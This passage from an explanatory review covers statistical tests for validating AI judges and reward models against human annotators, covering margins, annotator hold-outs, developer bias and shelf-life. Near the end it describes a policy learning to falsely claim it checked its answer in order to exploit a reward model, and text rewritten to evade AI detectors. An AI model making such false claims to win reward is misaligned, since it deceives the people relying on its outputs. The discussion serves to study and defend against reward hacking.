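Suppose a judge is closer to the rest of the panel than annotator 1 on 22 of 100 items, further away on 18, and tied on 60. Then $\rho^f=0.82$ and $\rho^h=0.78$. The difference $d_i$ is $-1$ on 22 items, $+1$ on 18 and 0 on 60, so its mean is $-0.04$. Its standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{40-100\times0.04^2}{99}}=0.634,$$

and the standard error is 0.0634. The result depends on the margin:

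| Margin | $t$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.04/0.0634=-0.63$ | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | $-0.14/0.0634=-2.21$ | 0.015 |
| 0.15 | $-0.19/0.0634=-3.00$ | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | $-0.24/0.0634=-3.78$ | 0.0001 |

Without a margin, the labels are not good evidence that the judge is closer to the panel than annotator 1, but adding a margin of 0.1 lowers the p-value to 0.015.

Whether a p-value of 0.015 counts as a win depends on the p-values for the other annotators. With three annotators, the correction sets limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the smallest, middle and largest p-value. If the other two p-values are 0.004 and 0.20, then 0.004 and 0.015 are both below their limits, so the judge wins against two of the three annotators and passes. If the other two are 0.03 and 0.20, all three p-values are above their limits, and the judge wins against none of the annotators.

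A large margin also allows a judge to win when it is worse than the human annotator. If the judge were closer on 15 items and further away on 24, a margin of 0.2 would still give $t=-1.77$ and a p-value of 0.04 before correction.

Calderon and colleagues suggest margins of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They argue that experts are more expensive, and that unreliable annotators call for a stricter margin because they are easy to match. These margins let a rater fall furthest short of the annotators whose labels are best. That may be sensible for a team trying to save money, but a team that wants to know whether its rater is as good as an expert should base the margin on the errors it can tolerate. It should also fix the margin before seeing any results. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly all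 of them failed on every dataset at margins below 0.05 and passed on every dataset at margins above 0.3.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two could not process images, so four models took the two image tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed:

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Margin | Models passing |
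|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment on aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star rating of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
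| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

The failures on MT-Bench are hard to interpret. Its items have 2.05 annotators on average, so removing one usually leaves only one to compare against. Closeness to one person is a noisy measure, since two experts agreed on only 66% of pairs. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that even a good judge is less likely to pass when the remaining annotators are inconsistent.

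A model can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. On the skin lesions, every model passed for color features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Ties cause a different problem. On consistency, one of SummEval's four criteria, 89% of the experts' majority ratings were 5 out of 5. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would tie on at least 89% of items and pass. This seems to be roughly how the small Mistral model passed on consistency. It also gave mostly 5s, and its ratings across all of SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues address this by weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that rare ratings count as much as common ones.

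Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the average winning rate on SummEval above 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without the examples, neither model had beaten any of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' scores closer to the distribution of the human scores. But the examples included the annotators' majority votes, so the models had been fitted to the group before the test held anyone out. Part of the improvement may come from matching habits of these annotators that other experts don't share, and a replacement test alone cannot show whether it does.

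Calderon and colleagues warn that a team's automated judge can also pass the test because the team compared it with careless annotators. They recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree with each other.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs annotators who each labelled many items, and many datasets have none. Crowdworkers may stop after a few items, and some published datasets don't identify annotators at all. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirement. Their alternative, AltRA-Test, uses only the set of labels on each item. (Calderon, Reichart and Dror all worked on it too, so its criticisms of the earlier test come partly from the people who designed that test.)

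The procedure repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset has, with replacement.
2. For each item drawn, pick $k$ of its human labels at random, usually three.
3. Make a second copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the $k$.
4. Compute the agreement within the human panels, $R_h$, and within the mixed panels, $R_m$, normally with Krippendorff's alpha.
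5. Record $R_m-R_h+\varepsilon$.

The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the recorded values is above zero. The margin adapts to how much people disagree:

$$\varepsilon=c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h).$$

The default is $c=0.1$, which Omar and colleagues chose for a panel size of $k_c=3$. With three labels per item, the margin is 0.01 when human agreement is 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.6.

The formulas also imply how much worse than a person the judge can be. In a panel of $k$ labels, the judge is involved in a fraction $2/k$ of the pairs. Let $D_{HH}$ be the average disagreement between two people on the same item, $D_{JH}$ the average disagreement between the judge and a person, and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, then

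$$R_m-R_h=\frac{2}{k}\cdot\frac{D_{HH}-D_{JH}}{D_e},\qquad 1-R_h=\frac{D_{HH}}{D_e}.$$

Apart from sampling noise, the judge passes when $R_m-R_h+\varepsilon>0$, which simplifies to

$$D_{JH}<\Big(1+\frac{c\,k_c}{2}\Big)D_{HH}=1.15\,D_{HH}.$$

If two people disagree on 20% of items, the judge can disagree with a person on up to 23%. The margin includes the factor $k_c/k$ so that the panel size $k$ cancels out.

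Omar and colleagues compared the tests on simulated annotators, so they knew which judges were more accurate than the annotators. With 200 items, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the better judges and about 1% of the worse ones. At any rate of accepting worse judges up to 5%, it accepted more of the better ones than the alternative annotator test did. Its advantage was largest with few items, and they suggest it comes from pooling all the labels instead of splitting them by annotator. In another simulation, the annotators shared a tendency to choose one particular wrong label and the judge did not. The alternative annotator test, with a margin of 0.1, accepted 18% of the worse judges, while AltRA-Test accepted 2%.

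The two tests can disagree about the same judge on real data. Nine of the datasets suited both tests, which gave 94 combinations of judge and dataset, and the tests agreed on 68 of them. AltRA-Test passed 44 and the alternative annotator test passed 42, so the kappa between their verdicts is only about 0.44. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alternative annotator test passed none. The correct verdict is rarely known on real data, so a team should choose its test in advance, as it does its margin.

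Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. With their default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations passed. Choosing the best prompting method for each judge raises the number to 95, but gives a judge up to five attempts to pass. With any single method, at most 83 passed.

The results varied a lot by dataset. Every judge passed on restaurant star ratings, while none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. The test did well on CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with known correct answers. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

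Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that, most of them about preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

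### Testing each group of annotators

A judge can pass by agreeing with the majority of annotators while disagreeing with a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different standards. Judges that followed the larger group passed often, but those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool, even if they made fewer errors by the smaller group's standards than its own members did.

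The group-wise variant of AltRA-Test runs the test separately on each group's labels. Its evaluation on DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, used 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with all the annotators pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

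All of these failures were narrow, and a judge tested 13 times has 13 chances to fail by bad luck. The three failures among Latinx annotators involve the same 22 people, so they are not independent evidence. They justify collecting more labels from that group, but they don't yet show that the judges serve it badly.

### Both tests treat items as the sample

Neither test measures how much the result would change with different annotators. In the alternative annotator test, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items. The winning rate is a share of the annotators on the panel and has no confidence interval.

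Suppose a judge faces three annotators on 10,000 items, and the mean differences $\bar d$ are $-0.04$, $-0.10$ and $0.02$. Each has a standard error of about 0.006. With a margin of 0.1, the judge wins against all three by a huge distance. Now treat the annotators as the sample. The mean of the three values is $-0.04$ and their standard deviation is 0.06, so the 95% interval for the average annotator is

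$$-0.04\pm4.303\times\frac{0.06}{\sqrt3}=-0.04\pm0.149,$$

or $-0.19$ to $0.11$. The upper end is beyond the margin, so the data are compatible with a judge that would lose to the average annotator in the wider population. More items would not help. Ten annotators with the same spread would narrow the interval to between $-0.08$ and $0.003$. (The calculation is rough, because each annotator's score depends on the others on the panel.)

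The mathematical guarantee for AltRA-Test likewise assumes that items are independent draws from a population, and that their number grows. In four of the 20 datasets, the same people labelled every item, so resampling items brings in no new people. Measuring Hate Speech, by contrast, has 7,912 annotators, who each labelled about six items, and in the persuasion dataset nobody labelled more than two. Resampling items in these two datasets also partly resamples people, so the result reflects some of the variation within that pool, but it does not cover people whom another firm would recruit and train.

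A team with labels from several firms can combine the two kinds of test by fitting the rater without one firm's labels, running a replacement test on that firm's annotators, and repeating this for each firm. A pass then means that the rater could stand in for people whose labels had no influence on it. For tests across several domains, Calderon and colleagues recommend applying the correction to all the p-values together, computing a winning rate for each domain, and reporting how many domains the judge passed in. The same advice applies to firms. Three annotators at each of five firms, for example, would give 15 p-values to correct together.

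### When several ratings are defensible

All these tests count a mismatch between two labels as a disagreement about the item, but sometimes the annotators find both ratings acceptable and just choose differently between them. For example, a comment might be toxic if it is sincere and harmless if it is a joke, but an annotator who can tick only one box has to choose. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater selects one option, from a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

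Consider one comment, rated many times by people and by two invented judges:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, when both labels seem reasonable, people choose "not toxic" and judge A chooses "toxic". If raters must pick one label (forced choice), judge B matches people exactly and judge A is 30 points off. If they instead mark every label they find reasonable (response sets), judge A matches people and judge B does not. A moderation service that removes anything a reasonable person could call toxic would therefore do better with judge A, but an ordinary forced-choice validation would select judge B.

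Forced-choice labels cannot reveal this problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several options apply. The simplest solution is therefore to add an option such as "maybe" and define when to use it.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could give one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their response-set measure selected. They did not collect response sets from people, so they assumed a probability that someone who did not choose an option when forced to pick one would also have accepted it. They varied that probability over the range they had estimated for the judges. In an earlier version with eight models, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole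 distribution of labels rather than the majority vote, selected almost equally good judges until the probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. How much indeterminacy matters in practice therefore depends on the actual probability among human raters, which the experiments did not measure.

In the simulations, 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to correct the remaining forced-choice labels almost as well as complete response sets would have.

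In a prediction test, response sets can help explain why a rater scores low on a new annotator. If the rater's verdicts often differ from the annotator's first choice but usually fall within their response set, the two mainly differ in how they choose among acceptable answers, and clearer instructions may fix that. If the verdicts fall outside the set, the annotator considers them wrong. The team should also check how often other annotators' labels fall within the set, because someone who accepts every option will never find a verdict wrong.

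## Holding out the developers and models being rated

A rater that works for new annotators can still fail on the outputs of a new model. That model may be the next release in a known family, a model from a developer whose outputs were not in the fitting data, or a model being trained on the rater's own scores. The last case is harder to test because the rater's errors influence what the model writes.

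### Judges fitted to older models

Singh and colleagues measured how well fine-tuned judges rate the outputs of newer models. They divided nine open-weight models into two groups by how often each solved olympiad-style problems from the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset. The weaker group (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The stronger group (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B) solved 42% to 50%. They treat the weaker group as old and the stronger group as new, which is only roughly right, since Ministral 8B came out a month after Qwen2.5.

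Each test item is a question with two responses from the same model, only one of which reaches the correct answer. A judge therefore can't pick the better response by recognising which model wrote it. Singh and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted a judge as right only if it chose the correct response both times, so guessing would score 25%.

They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) with three recipes, using explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce GPT-4o's correct judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a correct judgement to an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two. For each base model and recipe, they fitted one judge to 70,000 pairs from older models and another to 70,000 pairs from newer models. They then tested both judges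 on 2,500 pairs from each generation, with the same unseen questions for both.

Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the accuracy on generation $e$ of a judge fitted to generation $t$. The study's main measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}}),\\
\text{RefreshAdvantage}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}),\\
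\text{BackCompatibility}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}}).
\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves to newer models. RefreshAdvantage is what a team gains on newer models by fitting a new judge to them, and BackCompatibility is what the new judge gains or loses on older models. These are the results on DeepScaleR, in percentage points:

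| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
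| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine old judges did worse on newer models, and refitting improved all nine. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest changes may be noise. Singh and colleagues also conclude that larger judges gain more from refitting with DPO, but in the text they attribute the 7.6-point gain to the wrong judge. With DPO alone, the 24B judge gained 4.4 points and the Ministral judge gained 4.3.

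The drop on newer models does not by itself show that the judges had become outdated. Singh and colleagues also tested the three base models before any fine-tuning, and these scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on newer models' responses too. Stronger models may simply make mistakes that are harder to spot. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same pairs. Averaged over the nine settings, the accuracies are:

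| | Tested on older models | Tested on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to older models | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Fitted to newer models | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Fitting to newer models raised accuracy on newer models by 4.1 points and lowered it on older models by 1.1. The drop on older models suggests that newer responses are not just better data for fitting, since better data should have helped on both. If a mismatch between fitting and test data lowers accuracy by the same amount in either direction, it accounts for $(4.1+1.1)/2=2.6$ of the 4.1 points, and the other 1.5 come from newer responses being better data for fitting in general.

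The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, where Singh and colleagues fitted only the two Mistral base models. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer models and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from refitting. How quickly a judge becomes outdated therefore seems to depend on the task, although the MMLU-Pro judges also had less fitting data (10,000 pairs).

### Updating an old judge

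A team can continue training an old judge on newer responses instead of fitting a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO, training each old judge for one more pass through newer data.

| Base model | Tested on | Old judge | Updated judge | New judge from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer models | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older models | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
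| Ministral 8B | Newer models | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Older models | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Newer models | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Older models | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

By these accuracies, the updated judges are still about 4 points behind judges fitted from scratch on newer models, which contradicts Singh and colleagues' claim that updating largely removes the advantage of starting from scratch. The figures they plot as the remaining advantage (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points) match the updated judge's gain over the old one. The comparison also slightly favors the judges fitted from scratch, because they made three passes through the newer data.

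The Ministral judge also shows why a team should report accuracy on known and new sources, not only the gap between them. Updating the judge shrank its gap from 1.6 points to 0.4 because its accuracy fell on older models and did not change on newer ones.

### New questions cost as much as new models

With the generation kept fixed, the DeepScaleR judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on new responses to questions they were trained on in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2. Before fine-tuning, the base models did about equally well on both sets, with differences between −1.7 and +0.4 points, so the unseen questions were not much harder and the judges had learned something about the particular questions during fine-tuning.

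The losses from newer models and unseen questions can add up. The old 24B judge trained with both recipes was right on 76.9% of new pairs from older models when the questions were familiar, but on only 65.2% when the models were newer and the questions unseen. A team that holds out a developer's models but reuses its prompts would miss part of that drop in accuracy.

The study holds out model generations, not developers. Singh and colleagues left out models from the developer of each judge's base model, so the Llama judges, for example, were fitted and tested on models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The 3.6-point drop is therefore the average for new releases from developers already in the fitting data.

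### AI-text detectors on unseen models

A classifier that tells AI-written text from human text can be tested on new developers without anyone having to label the outputs. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned five detectors on HC3, a dataset that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. They matched the lengths of the human and AI answers so that a detector could not rely on length. They then ran the detectors, without refitting them, on text from five models: TinyLlama 1.1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI made none of these models, so every developer in the test was new to the detectors.

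The detector built on RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the five models' answers to HC3's questions. The detector built on DeBERTa, a similar model, had an AUC of 0.499 to 0.607 on the same models' answers to questions from another dataset, ELI5. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle and a change of model is a minor one.

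That contrast involves two different detectors. On text from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the hardest of the five models to detect, RoBERTa's AUC also fell on ELI5, but only to 0.858. DeBERTa's AUC was 0.923 on the same model with HC3's questions. A third detector, built on BERT, had AUCs of 0.969 on Llama 2 and 0.917 on Qwen2.5 1.5B with HC3's questions. With ELI5's questions, its AUCs were 0.973 on Llama 2 and 0.876 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Changing the model affected BERT's AUC at least as much as changing the dataset. A test would need to hold out datasets to find DeBERTa's failure and models to find BERT's weakness on Qwen.

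DeBERTa erred mainly on the human text, giving human answers an average AI score of 0.85 in ELI5, compared with 0.22 in HC3. This would explain why its AUC was low whichever model wrote the AI text. Differences in how the datasets were collected or cleaned may be more important than subject matter, which is an unlikely cause because more than two thirds of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The AUC may also be unreliable when nearly all the scores are close to 1, because tiny differences then determine the ranking. In another test, the same detector had an AUC of 0.876 on ELI5 with text from Mistral 7B, but its accuracy was only 57%.

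Baidya and colleagues also fitted simpler classifiers to one model's text at a time and tested them on the other models. These AUCs are for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, applied to text embeddings:

| Fitted to | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.976 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.844 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.992 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 |
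| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.941 |

Among the tests on a different model, AUC was lowest for the pair of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, both from Meta, and highest for two sizes of Qwen2.5. At least in this small set, sharing a developer mattered less than sharing a generation. A team that holds out developers should therefore also check how a rater handles new generations from the developers it keeps.

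In a study by Baidya and colleagues, how much a model's text differed from the fitting data was clearly not a useful warning of which models would be hardest, so it could not have replaced the test. They used three measures of distance from ChatGPT's text. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT but caused the largest falls in AUC. If anything, greater distance went with smaller falls, but only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so this pattern may be chance.

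Detectors of machine-written text are a limited guide to how well judges of quality will work on models from new developers. Detectors rely on signs that a machine wrote the text, and models from different companies may share many of those signs. The features of good and bad work, which a judge has to recognise, could differ more between developers.

### How a judge comes to favor one developer

A judge can favor a developer's models without recognising them if it prefers a feature common in their outputs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured two such preferences in five prompted judges. The style test paired an answer formatted in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) with the same content in plain prose. The length test paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the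 share of pairs in which the judge prefers the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other.

| Judge | Developer | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | +0.10 | −0.04 |

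With 50 length pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be due to chance. The differences in style bias are much larger. They probably do not reflect a real readability advantage for markdown, because two people who rated 30 of the style pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time. On those same pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

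The effect on a developer depends on how often its models use the favored style. Let $b$ be the judge's style bias, and let developers A and B use markdown in shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of their responses. If their responses are equally good and style is all that sways the judge, A's share of wins minus B's share is

$$b\big[p_A(1-p_B)-p_B(1-p_A)\big]=b\,(p_A-p_B).$$

Suppose A uses markdown 80% of the time and B 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias would give A a lead of 38 points (69% of wins to 31% if there are no ties), and GPT-4o's would give it a lead of 5 points. A judge validated only on developers with similar formatting could pass easily and then underrate a new developer whose models write in plain prose.

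Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own developer's models. Soumik tested for it with pairs of answers to the same question from different developers' models. On the 50 pairs comparing Gemini with Claude, the judges' preferences varied and did not consistently favour their own family. However, these pairs have no built-in correct answer, and Soumik notes that a judge's preference for one model's answers may reflect real differences in quality.

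Reference labels can separate the two explanations. For a developer $d$, a team can compute

$$B_d=\text{judge's win rate for }d-\text{annotators' win rate for }d$$

on the same comparisons between $d$'s responses and other developers' responses. Agreement alone can hide this error. Take 200 comparisons in which annotators prefer $d$'s response 100 times, and a judge that disagrees with them on 40. If the disagreements are split evenly, $d$ still wins half the comparisons and $B_d$ is 0. If all 40 go against $d$, its win rate falls to 30% and $B_d$ is −20 points. Agreement is 80% in both cases. The pairs in the shelf-life study could not reveal a bias of this kind, because both responses came from the same model.

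Running several judges on the same comparisons helps to identify why $B_d$ is positive. If it is positive only for the judge that $d$ developed, self-preference is a plausible explanation. If it is positive for every judge, the judges more likely share a preference for something $d$'s models do.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, checked for self-preference by replacing judges. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of AI agents' actions by majority vote. For four rated models that shared a developer with a panel member, Shang and colleagues replaced that member with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of actions rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and the 95% interval for every change included zero.

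The result supports using the panel, but it is weaker evidence about the individual judges. When two members agree, replacing the third cannot change the verdict, so one judge could strongly favor its own developer without much effect on the majority verdict. The vendor left out in Shang and colleagues' leave-one-vendor-out analysis is the judge's developer. The outputs under test stay the same, so the analysis does not show how the panel would rate a new developer's agents.

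Human labels can favor a developer too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a GPT or Claude model after reading an accurate, flattering or unflattering description of it. Before using the model, those who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of their work. Participants rated whole models rather than single responses, so the effect on ordinary labels may be smaller. Hiding the model's name from annotators is still an easy precaution, since an automated rater could otherwise learn a developer's reputation from the reference labels.

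### Balanced samples and held-out developers

Validation samples often include outputs from several developers. Shang and colleagues collected human labels for 243 judgements of outputs from four models. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to mark data-analysis answers from five developers' models, and a blind human audit agreed with its marks 93.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.86). DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five models being marked and finished last, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself. It had a reference answer for every question, which left little room for subjective judgement.

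A balanced sample has the same number of outputs from each developer. This stops one developer from dominating the average and makes it possible to compare errors between developers. Holding a developer out means not using its outputs in any choice made with labels. Shang and colleagues used the human-labelled samples to refine their rubrics and choose their three-judge panel, so the four models in those samples were not held out. The panel then rated 20 models.

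Balancing the rated models across conditions is enough for some comparisons. Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score their participants' work, and equal numbers of people worked with GPT and Claude models under each kind of description. If GPT-5 scored work done with GPT models too highly, it would have raised the scores for all the descriptions by about the same amount. That would bias a comparison between GPT and Claude but have little effect on the comparison between descriptions.

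A balanced sample can also do the job of a held-out test when the rater has no fitted parts. If a team writes a judge's prompt before seeing any labels and never changes it, every developer in the sample is new to the prompt, and the results for each developer can go straight into the prediction interval for a new one. (The judge's base model may still be related to some of them.)

Validation also requires enough human labels for each developer. *AURA-Eval*, by Shang and colleagues, had 84 human-labelled samples for action safety, its most important outcome. The most common verdict of a larger, five-judge panel matched the human label on 78.6% of them, with an interval from 68.7% to 86.0%. If the four models had 21 samples each, the interval for a single model would extend about 18 points either way. A judge could therefore be much worse on one developer's agents without this being detectable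 from the sample.

None of these judge studies fits a judge without one developer's outputs and then tests it on that developer. Data like those of Singh and colleagues would be enough to do it. Let $J_{-d}$ be a judge fitted without developer $d$, and $J_{\text{all}}$ a judge fitted to the same number of pairs drawn from all developers. The accuracy of $J_{-d}$ on $d$ is the figure to report for a new developer. The difference

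$$G_d=\text{Acc}_d(J_{\text{all}})-\text{Acc}_d(J_{-d})$$

is the part of the loss that comes from never having seen $d$. Like RefreshAdvantage, it compares two judges on the same test pairs, so it isn't affected by whether $d$'s responses are harder to judge. If three developers supplied equal shares of 70,000 pairs, $J_{-d}$ would have about 46,700, and $J_{\text{all}}$ should be fitted to a random 46,700 as well. The test questions should be new to both judges. The test should also include pairs that set $d$'s responses against other developers', so that the team can compute $B_d$ and decide whether the judge needs a correction for that developer.

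### Reward models and the policies trained on them

A reward model also has to score the policy, the model that developers are training with its scores. Training changes the policy's outputs in response to those scores, including mistaken ones, whereas a new developer's models differ from known ones for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The policy is therefore not exchangeable with released models, and a reward model that passes on every held-out developer may still fail on the policy.

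For example, suppose 1% of a model's ordinary responses falsely claim to have checked the answer, and a reward model gives those responses higher scores than any others. In a test on ordinary responses, this fault can lower agreement with the labels by at most one percentage point. Now suppose a team generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. The chance that the chosen response contains the false claim is $1-0.99^n$:

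| Responses per prompt | Chosen response contains the false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the false claim adds $5\beta$ to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, training multiplies the odds of the claim by $e^5\approx148$, which raises its frequency from 1% to 60%.

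The shelf-life study does not measure this effect, because its judges did not supply the reward for any of the newer models. Baidya and colleagues come a little closer to measuring it with an experiment in which a small language model rewrote AI text to seem more human. After two rounds of rewriting, RoBERTa's AUC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.962, and the AUC of DistilBERT, a smaller detector, fell from 0.990 to 0.857. At a fixed threshold, DistilBERT caught 99.5% of the original AI texts but only 67.5% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting model had no access to the detectors' scores. A policy trained directly on those scores would be more likely to find each detector's weaknesses, so these drops may understate the problem.

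To test a reward model on its own policy, a team can save the policy at several points during training and have people label a sample of outputs from each. The reward model is failing if its scores keep rising while the human scores level off or fall. With less work, the team can check the reward model before any training by running best-of-$n$ sampling on the starting model and labeling the winners. In the example, 500 ordinary responses would include about 5 false claims, while 500 winners from groups of 64 would include about 240.

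If the team then refits the reward model to the policy's outputs, it needs to test the revised model on outputs from a new policy trained with it, because that policy may learn to exploit a different mistake in the reward model.

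## Holding out datasets and deployment sites

A new dataset or deployment usually means new requests, new annotators and a new way of choosing items. How much worse a rater does on it depends largely on how much of the rater was fitted to the earlier data. A classifier trained entirely on a pool of labelled datasets did much worse on datasets outside the pool. But a panel of prompted judges did almost as well on new data, because the labels had been used only to decide which judges to trust.

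### A classifier fitted to a pool of datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These classifiers rate a language model's inputs instead of its outputs, but teams fit and test them in the same way as output raters. The main one is a probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. The data consist of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious.

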